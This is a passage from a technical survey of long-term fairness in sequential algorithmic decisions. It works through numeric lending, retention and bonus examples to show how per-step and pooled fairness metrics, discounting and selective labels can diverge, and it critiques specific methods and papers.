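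The equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising lender did. The extra loans led to more defaults, and the credit gap between the groups became wider than under the profit-maximiser, much as one would expect from the one-round model. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan concludes that the equal-opportunity lender could be considered better or worse for the group, depending on whether welfare is measured by credit scores or by loans.

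Running the simulation for longer doesn't settle whether to measure fairness by loans received or by later credit scores. A count of loans includes the value of a loan to someone whose score later falls, for instance if it paid for a car they needed for work, but it also counts every default as a benefit. The fault is in the equal opportunity criterion, which doesn't specify whether it is supposed to protect access to loans or borrowers' later scores.

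The experiment's second result was that equal true positive rates at every step did not produce equal true positive rates over the whole simulation. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose that in both groups, the bank approves 80% of would-be repayers in the first year and 40% in the second.

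| Group | Would-be repayers, year 1 | Approved | Would-be repayers, year 2 | Approved | TPR over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 900 | 720 | 100 | 40 | 76% |
| A | 100 | 80 | 900 | 360 | 44% |

The bank passes the test each year, but a creditworthy member of group A was much less likely to get a loan, because most of group A's creditworthy applicants arrived in the strict year. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, write the pooled rate as a weighted sum of the yearly rates, where each year's weight is its share of the group's would-be repayers. With equal yearly rates, the pooled gap is therefore

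$$\sum_t \text{TPR}(t)\,\big(w_B(t)-w_A(t)\big),$$

which is 0.8(0.9 − 0.1) + 0.4(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.32 in the example. It is zero if the rate never changes, or if both groups' creditworthy applicants arrive at the same pace.

A profit-maximising bank has a reason to vary the rate in exactly the harmful way. In the earlier worked example with demographic parity, the bank approved 90% of both groups if group A made up less than a quarter of the population, and 40% of both if it made up more. The level lender in the first table follows this rule. It is generous while few members of group A apply and becomes strict once many do, because at that point parity makes generosity expensive. Over the run it approves 70% of group B's applicants and 50% of group A's. This is a case of the learner finding a cheap way to comply, since any constant rate would have satisfied parity at every step and in total.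 (In that example group A's scores actually do better in the strict period, so loans and scores point in opposite directions here too.)

### Totals over the whole run

A constraint on totals would catch the level lender, but the bank can still choose which group to serve first. Suppose it makes one loan per step to group B for 20 steps, then one per step to group A for the next 20. Every loan produces the same initial gain, which then grows by 5% per step. The initial gains add up to the same total for each group by the end of the run, but with growth included, group B's gains are worth 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times as much as group A's.

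The swapping lender also exploits the fact that gaps in opposite directions cancel. Adding up the gaps' sizes regardless of direction prevents this. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach and limits the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. It measures disparity at each step as half the squared difference between the groups' rates, so a 10-point gap adds 0.005 to the sum and a 40-point gap adds 0.08. A 10-point gap that lasts for all 150 steps adds 0.75, about as much as nine steps with a 40-point gap. The limit therefore allows a small permanent disadvantage or a short severe one, and the learner will choose whichever is more profitable.

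Rates introduce a further complication, because one can average the rates of the separate steps or divide one total by another. *Long-term benefit rate* is the name of a measure from *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) that divides last. For each group, it adds up the benefits over the run, adds up the need over the run, and takes the ratio:

$$R_g=\frac{S_g}{D_g}.$$

For equal opportunity, the benefit $S_g$ is the expected number of would-be repayers who get loans, and the need $D_g$ is the expected number of would-be repayers. In the two-year example, averaging the yearly rates gives 60% for both groups and therefore no gap, but dividing total benefit by total need gives 76% and 44%. The results differ because dividing the totals weights every would-be repayer equally, while averaging the rates gives each of the 100 in a quiet year nine times the weight of each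 of the 900 in a busy one.

The difficulty is in training. Reinforcement-learning algorithms expect an objective that is a sum of per-step rewards, and a ratio of two sums doesn't have this form, because the value of one more approval depends on everything else that happens during the run. The quotient rule from calculus offers a way around this. The gradient, which is the direction in which training should adjust the policy, is

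$$\nabla R_g=\frac{1}{D_g}\left(\nabla S_g-R_g\,\nabla D_g\right).$$

$S_g$ and $D_g$ are ordinary sums, so standard methods can estimate their gradients. Most of these methods use an advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* derives a "fairness-aware advantage function" that reduces the gradient of the benefit rate to a standard one. A common algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in each update, can then train the policy. The resulting method, ELBERT-PO, had the lowest bias of the methods compared in several simulated environments and kept rewards high.

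The term $-R_g\nabla D_g$ leaves open the loophole described earlier, in which refusals make people less creditworthy and so remove them from the count. If 440 of group A's 1,000 would-be repayers get loans, and early refusals keep 300 of the other 560 from becoming would-be repayers, the rate rises from 44% to 440/700, or 63%, with no additional loans. The order of the loans still doesn't affect an undiscounted benefit rate, so a group that the bank serves last can have the same rate as one it serves first.

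### Discounted sums

Discounting penalises the swapping lender because its early favouritism toward group B counts far more than its later favouritism toward group A. But discounting also gives late gaps almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gap at step 30 has about 4% of the weight of a gap now (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). A bank could treat both groups identically for 30 steps, then approve everyone in group B and refuse everyone in group A forever, and its discounted gap would be only 4.2 points, which would pass a test with a tolerance of five.

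Deng and colleagues suggest a variant for processes with no end date, in which each step has its own limit:

$$\gamma^h\,|d(h)|\le c_h.$$

If the limit $c_h$ stays at 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9, the permitted gap exceeds 100 points from step 29 onward, so the constraint no longer restricts anything. To keep the constraint meaningful, the designer would have to shrink the limit at the same rate as the discount, which would cancel the discounting.

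A higher discount factor helps, since at 0.99 step 30 keeps 74% of its weight. But designers usually choose the factor to suit the bank's profits or to make training stable, and neither is a good reason to give later refusals less weight. The length of a step also matters, since 30 steps could mean a month or several decades.

Using different conventions for profit and fairness also creates a problem. If the bank discounts its profits at 0.9 per step but the fairness term is an undiscounted total, a loss-making loan that closes the gap costs the bank only 4% as much at step 30 as at step 0. Training then favors postponing these loans to the end of the run, when the borrowers have the least time to benefit from them.

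### Lenders that anticipate the population's response

Besides choosing a measure, the designer decides whether the lender optimises one step at a time or accounts for how today's decisions change tomorrow's applicants. Deng and colleagues apply the fairness constraint at every step but let the lender maximise its reward over an episode of several steps. Their algorithm uses past episodes to estimate how people's scores respond to decisions, then computes the best policy under those estimates. The constraint permits a wide gap at first and a narrower one as data accumulate. Applicants at every score keep a minimum chance of approval, so the lender continues to learn about people it would otherwise refuse.

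The lender's lost reward and its average gap per step both provably shrink roughly with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving either takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof requires that a person with any score has some chance of moving to any other score in one step, which is a strong assumption for credit scores. In an experiment based on FICO data, with five score levels and eight-step episodes, training ran for up to about 262,000 episodes and was repeated five times. The experiment deliberately made repayments from one group worth nine times as much to the lender as repayments from the other. For a given reward, the constrained method reached a smaller gap than a penalty on the gap did.

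In a footnote, Deng and colleagues attribute the harm that Liu and colleagues found to a mismatch between the institution's reward and people's well-being, and say that no existing method solves it. Their guarantee covers the gap in approvals, so a lender could meet it at every step while borrowers' scores fall.

Yin and colleagues instead limit the total disparity over the whole run. They simulate a population with two groups. The qualified share of each group changes from step to step according to evolutionary game theory, in which more successful behaviour becomes more common. The lender sets a threshold for each group. A myopic lender minimises an equal mix of its own loss and the parity gap at each step. A forward-looking algorithm, L-UCBFair, maximises the total reward under the disparity limit.

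The experiments compared the lenders on 16 starting populations over 150 steps, using features fitted to the Adult dataset. Under the myopic lender, the groups' qualification rates drifted apart, and the parity gap grew over time even though the lender tried to reduce it at every step. The forward-looking lenders steered both groups toward high qualification rates and ended up with better rewards.

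Yin and colleagues describe a trap in which a lender pursues short-term fairness, the underlying disparity widens, and the lender needs ever larger interventions. Their purely synthetic environment suggests how this can happen, because easier approval there makes people less likely to be qualified. If the lender lowers group A's threshold to equalise approvals, qualification in group A falls, so the lender has to lower it again. A forward-looking lender avoids this cycle by giving up some immediate reward.

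The opposite happens in Williams and Kolter's model, where more lending raises a group's average for most realistic parameter values. Neither group of researchers measured how real borrowers respond. Parity at every step can sustain itself if approval builds people's finances, but it can become harder to maintain each time if approval weakens their incentive to qualify.

The myopic lender in the comparison by Yin and colleagues has both a shorter horizon and a per-step fairness term. Adding a lender with a long horizon and per-step constraints, like that of Deng and colleagues, would show how much of the improvement comes from each difference. Without that lender, the experiment is better evidence for planning ahead than for measuring fairness in total rather than at each step.

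R-TD3, another algorithm from Yin and colleagues, puts more weight on fairness at later steps, whereas discounting gives more weight to earlier ones. The fairness weight rises steadily from almost zero at the start to 100% at the end, so at step 15 of 150 it is only 10%. Compared with the same algorithm without a fairness weight, R-TD3 reduced accumulated disparity but increased accumulated loss. It gives people who apply early little protection, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these early fairness violations may be hard to justify to those affected. Their guarantees for L-UCBFair also rely on many episodes, each with a fresh starting population, which a simulator can easily supply but a bank can't.

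### Aiming for a long-run state

The fairness measures discussed so far cover different periods, but most are still based on approvals. *Simulating Eutopia* criticises this focus, arguing that most research on long-term fairness measures disparities in momentary predictions instead of downstream equity. An alternative is to specify the condition the population should reach.

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) look for a single fixed policy that brings the system to a fair state and keeps it there. They model credit scores as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving from one score to another depends only on the current score, the group and the lender's policy. If every score can eventually lead to every other, and returns to a score aren't restricted to multiples of some fixed interval, the distribution of scores settles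 into the same stationary distribution wherever it starts. Rateike and colleagues search for the most profitable policy whose stationary distribution has an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.01.

A lender that retrained at every step with a penalty for unfairness reached about the same level of fairness as this long-term policy, but did so by lending to everyone. The long-term policy earned only slightly less than a retrained lender with no fairness term. In this simulation, a default leaves the borrower's score unchanged, so lending to everyone costs the lender money but can't lower anyone's score. If a default lowered the score by 150 points, as Liu and colleagues assumed, passing the fairness test this way could do serious harm.

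The method requires knowing how scores respond to decisions. Rateike and colleagues tested what happens without this knowledge, using simulations based on COMPAS, a dataset that records whether 5,278 people reoffended. "Utility" is the decision-maker's payoff.

| How the policy learned the dynamics | Utility in the long-run state | Gap in the long-run state | Sum of gaps over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
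| Known in advance | 0.0489 | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| Historical data only | 0.0486 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Live data, starting from a guess | 0.0425 | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| Historical data, then live updates | 0.0486 | 0.010 | 5.1 |

The policy trained on historical data has almost the same utility as the ideal one, but its gap is seven times the permitted 0.01. The optimiser enforced the limit on its own estimate of the long-run state, which was wrong. Only measurements from the deployed system would reveal the violation.

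Even with perfect knowledge, the long-run figure leaves out the transition. If the gap had been 0.009 throughout, the sum over 200 steps would have been 1.8 instead of 3.3, so almost half of the accumulated unfairness was in excess of the long-run level. Rateike and colleagues point out that common datasets record reoffending after two years and that loans can run for thirty. At two years per step, 200 steps would take 400 years. The population may settle much sooner, but if a policy is fair only in its final state, the people it treats unfairly before then could easily die before it becomes fair.

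*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) treats fairness along the way and fairness of the eventual outcome as separate requirements, partly because the law may require equal treatment at every step, however good the outcome. Its method, F-PPO, enforces short-term fairness by changing individual decisions. If the policy is nearly undecided about an applicant, and the opposite decision would reduce the equal-opportunity gap over the last 300 steps, the algorithm reverses the decision and trains on the result.

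The algorithm measures long-term fairness by the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' score distributions, which is the average number of points by which scores would have to move to make the distributions identical. It penalises any increase in this distance when the short-term gap exceeds 0.05 and rewards any decrease otherwise.

Hu and colleagues tested F-PPO on simulated loans, averaging over 10 runs. The short-term gap stayed below 0.1 for an equal-opportunity lender, for F-PPO, and for A-PPO, an earlier method that penalises this gap during training. Their profits were also similar. An auditor who measured only the short-term gap would have seen little difference between the three, but under A-PPO the distance between the groups' scores grew over time and was the largest of all the methods. Under F-PPO, that distance was the smallest and kept shrinking.

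F-PPO's fairness term has a potential loophole. While the short-term gap stays within 0.05, the algorithm rewards a decrease in the distance between the groups but doesn't penalise an increase. A learner could in principle collect the reward repeatedly by letting the groups drift apart and then bringing them back together. The distance shrank steadily in the loan experiment, which suggests that this didn't happen there. Penalising increases and rewarding decreases equally would remove the incentive, at least without discounting, because moving the groups apart and back together would then yield no net reward.

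Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, examine what such goals cost the lender. Their fairness condition is that the groups' mean scores end up within α of each other. The price of fairness is the share of the best achievable profit that the lender loses by meeting this condition, in the worst case:

$$\text{PoF}=\max_{I}\left(1-\frac{\text{best fair profit in case } I}{\text{best profit in case } I}\right).$$

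If the lender must meet the condition within a single step, the price approaches 1 as α approaches zero, which means that in the worst case the lender loses nearly all its profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that this can happen even when the two groups start out almost identical.

Over many steps, fairness can cost the lender little. The lender makes loans that are expected to raise borrowers' scores, even if it loses money on them at first. In the earlier worked example, these borrowers have a 75% chance of repaying. Their scores rise to the top of the scale, after which the lender profits from all of them. The gap between the groups closes partly because the better-off group's scores reach the top of the scale and can't rise further.

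The theorem's conditions are demanding. In one version, the people the lender selects must almost never fail. Another version has the lender make several loans to each person before adjusting the score. This brings the price of fairness to zero, but the version assumes that a loan raises the expected score at every score level, which rules out the harm that Liu and colleagues were worried about. The tolerance α must also be large enough to cover the people who never receive a loan because it would be expected to hurt both them and the lender. Jabbari and Wang check fairness only at the end of the run, and suggest checking it at every step in future work.

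Their simulation gives the idea some support where one of the conditions fails. It simulated a million people over 100 steps and averaged the results over five runs. The investment policy reduced the gap and had higher utility than a profit-maximising policy and two policies that controlled the gap at each step, one of them by forcing the expected gap to zero.

### Where short-term and long-term fairness conflict

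The two kinds of fairness conflict mostly while the groups are still unequal. Hu and colleagues prove that once the groups have similar score distributions, any decision rule that responds smoothly to scores has a small approval gap. If the distributions are 10 points apart, and each point changes the chance of approval by at most half a percentage point, the gap can't exceed five percentage points. Similar reasoning covers equal opportunity, given an additional assumption about who is qualified. The result doesn't cover a hard cut-off. If everyone in group A scores 649 and everyone in group B scores 650, a bank with a threshold of 650 approves everyone in group B and no one in group A.

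*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) analyses what happens before the distributions match. It measures long-term fairness by the difference between the groups' expected total gains in qualification, and divides this difference into three parts. The direct effect comes from the immediate change that loans make to borrowers' qualifications. The delayed effect arises because earlier decisions moved people into positions from which their qualifications develop differently. The third part is the difference that would exist even if the lender refused everybody, for example because one group's scores are rising for unrelated reasons.

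Lear and Zhang then compare this with a short-term criterion called benefit fairness, under which people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. When the groups contain the same mix of potential gains, benefit fairness makes the direct effect zero, and the short-term and long-term goals agree. When the mix differs, the goals can conflict. The unconstrained lender in the earlier worked example satisfied benefit fairness, because it made the same decision for everyone with the same expected gain. Group B still gained 47.25 points and group A only 10.5, because far more people in group B stood to gain. Lear and Zhang call the two goals incompatible in such cases, which is slightly too strong, since refusing everyone would satisfy benefit fairness and remove the direct effect.

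The experiments used the lending simulation from ML-fairness-gym with repayment data from two loan datasets. Methods that penalised the difference in total gains reduced it more than three baselines did, including A-PPO and a version of F-PPO with only its long-term part. Also penalising violations of benefit fairness tended to lower profits, but in one of the three settings it reduced the difference in gains further.

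Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. The total can therefore fall while the delayed effect barely changes, and it can be zero when a direct advantage for one group cancels an equal delayed advantage for the other, so the two effects are worth reporting separately. Equal gains leave the initial difference between the groups unchanged, so Lear and Zhang offer a second version of the measure that adds this difference.

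Help from outside the lending system can ease the conflict. Rateike and colleagues distinguish between changing people's current scores, for instance through a one-off subsidy, and changing how scores evolve, for instance by regulating the cost of credit. In their model, a one-off subsidy does not affect the long-run state, but it can reduce unfairness during the transition and make the transition shorter or longer. They conclude that short-term and long-term interventions need not conflict over the final state, but may compete for time and money. In this model, a lender that improves its fairness figures with a single subsidy but keeps its old policy will eventually return to the gap it would have had without the subsidy.

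## Deciding who is counted in the fairness metric

The long-term benefit rate can rise without any new loans if early refusals reduce the number of people who would repay. Most group metrics share this weakness because they are ratios, which a policy can improve either by doing more for the people in the denominator or by changing who is in it.

Suppose each of two groups contains 1,000 creditworthy people. In group B, 900 of them apply for a loan, but in group A only 200 do. The bank approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, so the true positive rates are equal and the reported gap is zero. Yet 720 people in group B get loans, and only 160 in group A. Among all creditworthy people,

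$$\text{share with loans}=\text{share who apply}\times\text{TPR},$$

which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for group B and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% for group A.

As with demographic parity, the gap can also close because people stop applying. Suppose group B's figures stay the same from year to year while group A's change like this:

| Group A | Creditworthy applicants | Approved | TPR among applicants | Share of all 1,000 with loans |
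|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 42% |
| Year 2 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 16% |

The reported gap falls from ten points to zero, while the number of loans to group A falls by more than 60%. This can happen simply because people stop applying, as women do in *Simulating Eutopia*, even if no one manipulates their features. The criterion is a poor choice here because it protects only those who still apply.

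An auditor would find the problem by dividing by all 1,000 creditworthy people, but would need outside data, for instance from a credit bureau, because the bank has no records of people who never applied. Some of those who didn't apply may have found a cheaper loan elsewhere or not wanted one, and the bank could fairly object to being blamed for them. The auditor would have to ask people why they stopped applying.

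### When badly served people leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model how a service can drive a group away. Their main example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors on some accents. Its developer retrains it in each round on data from the current users, minimising the average error. The number of users λ in group k then changes according to

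$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's error, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and $b_k$ is the number of new users per round. A small group contributes little to the average, so training neglects it. Its error rises, more of its members leave, and in the next round it contributes even less.

Suppose that in each round, every group gains 1,000 new users and loses a share of its existing users equal to its error rate. A group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. The error rates below are invented.

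| Model | Error, group B | Error, group A | Users, group B | Users, group A | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both groups | 20% | 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 80% |
| Favours group B | 5% | 50% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 91% |

Overall accuracy rises by 11 points, although accuracy for group A drops from 80% to 50%. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out this effect in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, where overall accuracy can improve because the shrinking group has less and less weight in the average.

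Groups that start out equal can become unequal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations then gave one group slightly less data, and retraining magnified the difference. In most runs, the smaller group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

A simpler example from the same paper shows why a fair starting point may not last. Half the users want the model to output −1 and half want +1, and a user's error is the squared distance from the number they want. An output of 0 minimises the average error and serves both halves equally. But if a few more +1 users turn up, the output that minimises the average error moves toward +1. The +1 users then have lower errors and are more likely to stay, which moves the output further. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition under which such a shift keeps growing,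 based on how strongly the mix of users affects each group's error and how strongly errors affect retention. If a share $e^{-R}$ of users with error R stays, the condition holds and the balance is unstable.

Their remedy is to minimise the worst average error over many possible reweightings of the data, which gives extra weight to users with high errors. The developer doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to, but does have to assume a minimum group size. In the simulation, accuracy for the smaller group stayed around 80%.

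Hashimoto and colleagues also collected data from people, which is rare in this literature. They built text-autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using one of the systems. Workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. With the robust method, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would continue rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Results for the Standard American English tweets fell slightly. Workers were assigned tweets in a dialect that was not necessarily their own. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds from the survey answers, so the study measured stated intentions to leave, not actual departures. The researchers advise against using the method for loans or admissions, because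 the people with the highest errors may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

To catch this kind of exit, an auditor would count everyone who has ever used the service and compare departure rates across groups. Accuracy among current users, even broken down by group, would not reveal it, because the people with the worst experience may already have left.

### Survivorship in a lending simulation

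In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues model lending in which people can exit. Their undated workshop paper, which cites work from 2025, reports preliminary results from synthetic data. They trained the lender on 4,000 simulated people and tested it on 1,000 others over five steps. Each person observes ten neighbours in a fixed social network, eight of them from the same group.

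A refused applicant leaves for good if they would have defaulted, if they could have repaid but the lender has now refused them twice in a row, or if the lender is refusing neighbours from their own group more often than other neighbours.

The simulation compares an unconstrained lender with lenders under three constraints: demographic parity, equal opportunity, and long-term counterfactual fairness. The last requires that a person's chance of approval at a chosen future step be the same if they belonged to the other group. "Long-term unfairness" measures how far accumulated decisions have driven the groups' outcomes apart, where zero is perfectly fair.

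| Constraint | Still applying at step 5 | Retention gap at step 2 | Retention gap at step 5 | Long-term unfairness at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

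With no constraint, the protected group leaves faster. The groups are about equally large, so an overall retention rate of 15% and a gap of 14 points mean that roughly 8% of the protected group and 22% of the other group are still applying at the end. When Dankloff and colleagues prevented people from leaving, measured unfairness was higher both with no constraint and under equal opportunity. Part of the apparent fairness in the normal runs was therefore survivorship bias, because people whom the lender had treated badly were no longer counted. The unconstrained lender's measured unfairness still rose from 0.096 to 0.244, but by less than it would have if everyone had stayed.

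Demographic parity has the worst long-term unfairness even though retention is nearly equal between groups by the last step, so an auditor can't rely on retention alone either. The unprotected group left faster under this constraint.

The good result for counterfactual fairness calls for some caution. Dankloff and colleagues took both the constraint and their measure of unfairness from one earlier paper, so the test favours the method designed with that measure in mind. The simulation also gives the unprotected group a larger automatic improvement at every step (1.0 against 0.2), whatever the lender decides. A lender that ignores the future will therefore struggle to keep the gap between the groups from growing.

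The retention figures also combine leavers who would have defaulted with those who could have repaid. A perfectly accurate lender would lose every applicant who would default and refuse no creditworthy ones, but its retention rate would still be lower for a group with more defaulters. An auditor should keep all 1,000 people in the denominator and separately count the leavers who could have repaid.

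### Refused applicants whose repayment is never observed

The metric leaves out applicants the lender refuses, because the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call such partly observed outcomes selective labels.

The simplest response is to compute fairness from the approved applicants only. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this fails completely for equal opportunity. Among approved applicants, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the gap is always zero, even if the lender refuses almost everyone in group A.

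A lender can instead predict which refused applicants would have repaid and include these predictions in the count, but errors in the predictions then affect the metric.

| | Approved repayers | Refused repayers, actual | Refused repayers, predicted | True TPR | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 75 | 60% | 80% |
| Group B | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 80% |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 20 points, because the lender was too pessimistic about the people it refused in group A and left 125 of them out of the denominator. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that training can exploit such errors by reducing the measured gap without improving the true one. For instance, it may be easier for the learner to satisfy a sensible criterion by refusing people whom the predictor wrongly expects to default than by approving more good applicants.

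The SELLF method tries to limit both the measured fairness gap and the bias from prediction errors. For some criteria, if each is at most 0.025, the true gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.05. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter. To estimate errors on refused applicants, SELLF gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble them. It also penalises policies that refuse people very unlike anyone the lender has approved before, because the lender has no good basis for predicting their behaviour. The theory requires that every kind of applicant who might be refused had some chance of approval earlier.

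Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in a lending simulation with ten credit-score levels. They compared it with methods including ELBERT, the method based on the long-term benefit rate. A repayment raises the score by one level, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender starts with funds of 1,000, gains 0.2 on a repayment and loses 0.8 on a default.

| Lender | Information used for fairness | True equal-opportunity gap | Lender's funds |
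|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | None | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, penalises the gap | Approved applicants | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS, constrains the gap | Approved applicants | 0.41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | Approved applicants | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| POCAR with true outcomes | Everyone | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | Approved applicants and predictions | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The three methods that measured fairness on approved applicants did little or nothing to reduce the gap, because the quantity they were trying to reduce was already zero. SELLF's gap matched that of the lender that knew everyone's true outcome. (The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 0.05, not 0.03.) This cost SELLF considerable profit. Starting from 1,000, it gained 246, while the profit-only lender gained 625.

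The advantage was smaller in the other two simulations. In one based on criminal records, SELLF reduced the gap in decision accuracy to 0.05, compared with 0.06 for ordinary POCAR. In one based on a Brazilian school exam, no method brought the gap in qualifications below 0.12, although the target was 0.05.

SELLF reduces the gap partly by approving riskier applicants. This gives the lender information, but it also exposes more borrowers to default, which the true positive rate doesn't measure.

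*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on groups about which the lender has little data. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and estimates 75% for two applicants. The margin of error might be two points for the first, who is from a well-documented group, and ten for the second, who is from a group the bank has rarely served. The bank can be fairly sure about refusing the first applicant, but the second may well qualify. One strategy Lee and colleagues test is to lend to a random selection of applicants whose margin of error includes the threshold.

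The study simulated ten quarters of lending, because only a simulation can show what refused applicants would have done. Simple exploration, exploration weighted by the chance of repayment, and exploration based on margins of error all performed much like a lender that didn't explore. Only a method that also counts the estimated consequences of refusals performed differently. It considerably reduced the differences between groups without reducing profit when the recorded outcomes were biased, but earned somewhat less than the others when they weren't.

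This method may not have worked for the intended reason. Lee and colleagues define the utility of a refusal so that turning away a good borrower counts as a loss. If the gain and the loss are both 1, refusing someone with a 70% chance of repaying should have a utility of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. But the training formula in the paper gives the same refusal a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the code follows the formula, the model can raise its score by predicting more repayments among the people it refuses. These higher predictions could happen to correct for records that understate repayment, which would fit the pattern of results.

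With selective labels, the lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. A count of all applicants, including those refused, would expose a problem, but an auditor can estimate it only if the lender approves some people it would otherwise refuse, or if outside records show how refused applicants handled similar loans elsewhere. Lee and colleagues caution that approving people at random may be unlawful in some settings, since two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions.

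### Equal pay in every period, unequal pay over time

A policy that treats everyone present identically can still treat groups unequally over time if it changes who is present. In *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement*, Freund and Hssaine (2022) study an organisation that pays bonuses to keep workers or customers. In one example, an employer pays everyone smaller bonuses in certain years, which turn out to be the years with more women on the staff. Bonuses are equal within each year, but women receive less on average across years.

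The formal construction has two types of workers. Among patient workers, 10% leave after a period without a bonus and none leave after a period with one. Among impatient workers, all leave after a period without a bonus and half leave after a period with one. Suppose 10 patient and 100 impatient workers join in every period, and the firm pays everyone the same bonus in odd periods and nobody in even periods. The number of workers of each type then settles into a repeating pattern.

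| Period | Patient workers | Impatient workers | Who gets a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 190 | 100 | Everyone |
| Even | 200 | 150 | Nobody |

Patient workers get a bonus in 190 of every 390 periods they work, or 49%. Impatient workers get one in 100 of every 250, or 40%. A bonus persuades 50 impatient workers to stay for another period, in which they never get a bonus. An auditor who compared the two types in any single period would find no difference.

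Freund and Hssaine also claim that alternating earns the firm more than any policy that uses the same bonus lottery in every period. Their proof compares alternating with never paying a bonus, but in the second case it counts only the 110 new arrivals and omits the 90 patient workers who would have stayed on from earlier periods. If a worker brings in 0.9 times the cost of a bonus per period, never paying earns 180 from all 200 workers, while alternating earns only 143. No bonus is worth paying under the paper's assumptions. Of every ten patient workers who receive a bonus, one would otherwise have left. That worker stays ten more periods on average, so a bonus brings in an average of 0.9 and costs 1.

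The idea does work with different numbers. Suppose 4% of patient workers leave after a bonus instead of none, and each worker brings in 1.8 times the cost of a bonus. Never paying and always paying then both earn 360 per period. Choosing between the two at random with fixed odds earns less, while alternating earns about 360.6. The shares of periods with a bonus are again 49% and 40%. So a profit-maximising learner could earn more by discriminating through timing, but in this example the gain is less than 0.2%.

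Open discrimination is much more profitable in another of their examples. Patient workers stay for a bonus of 10, impatient ones stay only for 15, and anyone offered less leaves. Each period 25 patient and 50 impatient workers join, and the firm wants a workforce of 100. It can identify patient workers by offering 10 and seeing who stays, then keep 25 of them for 250 per period. The cheapest lottery open to everyone gives 15 to a random quarter of the workforce and costs 375. A comparison within a single period would reveal the discriminatory policy, because the firm pays the two types differently at the same time.

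To rule out discrimination through timing as well, Freund and Hssaine require each type to receive nearly the same distribution of bonuses over any sufficiently long stretch. In a simplified version of their model, with no random fluctuations and everyone leaving at the lowest level of pay, they prove that no changing schedule satisfying this rule can beat the best fixed lottery. The best lottery never needs more than two bonus levels.

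To expose the alternating policy, an auditor has to count everyone the firm has ever employed and divide bonuses by periods worked rather than the number of people hired. In the original example, patient workers receive 9.5 bonuses per person hired and impatient workers receive 0.5. Most of that difference arises because patient workers stay longer, so it would remain large even if both types got a bonus in the same share of their periods.

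## Allocating inspections, college places and vaccines

A bank knows how many applicants it approved, but a city that sends out inspectors can't calculate what share of violations they found, because it has no list of the ones they missed. ML-fairness-gym, the suite used in the lending experiment Srinivasan describes, also has small models of inspections, college admissions and disease control. According to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*, the suite's developers caution that a policy that performs best in these environments won't necessarily do so in the real world.

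### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, start from the goal that each district's share of the police should match its share of the crime. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences a month, nine patrols go to A and one to B, and each patrol records ten offences. The records then show 90 offences in A and 10 in B. By these figures the goal is met exactly, although an offence in A is nine times as likely to be recorded. If the city had started with one patrol in A and nine in B, that split would have matched the records too.

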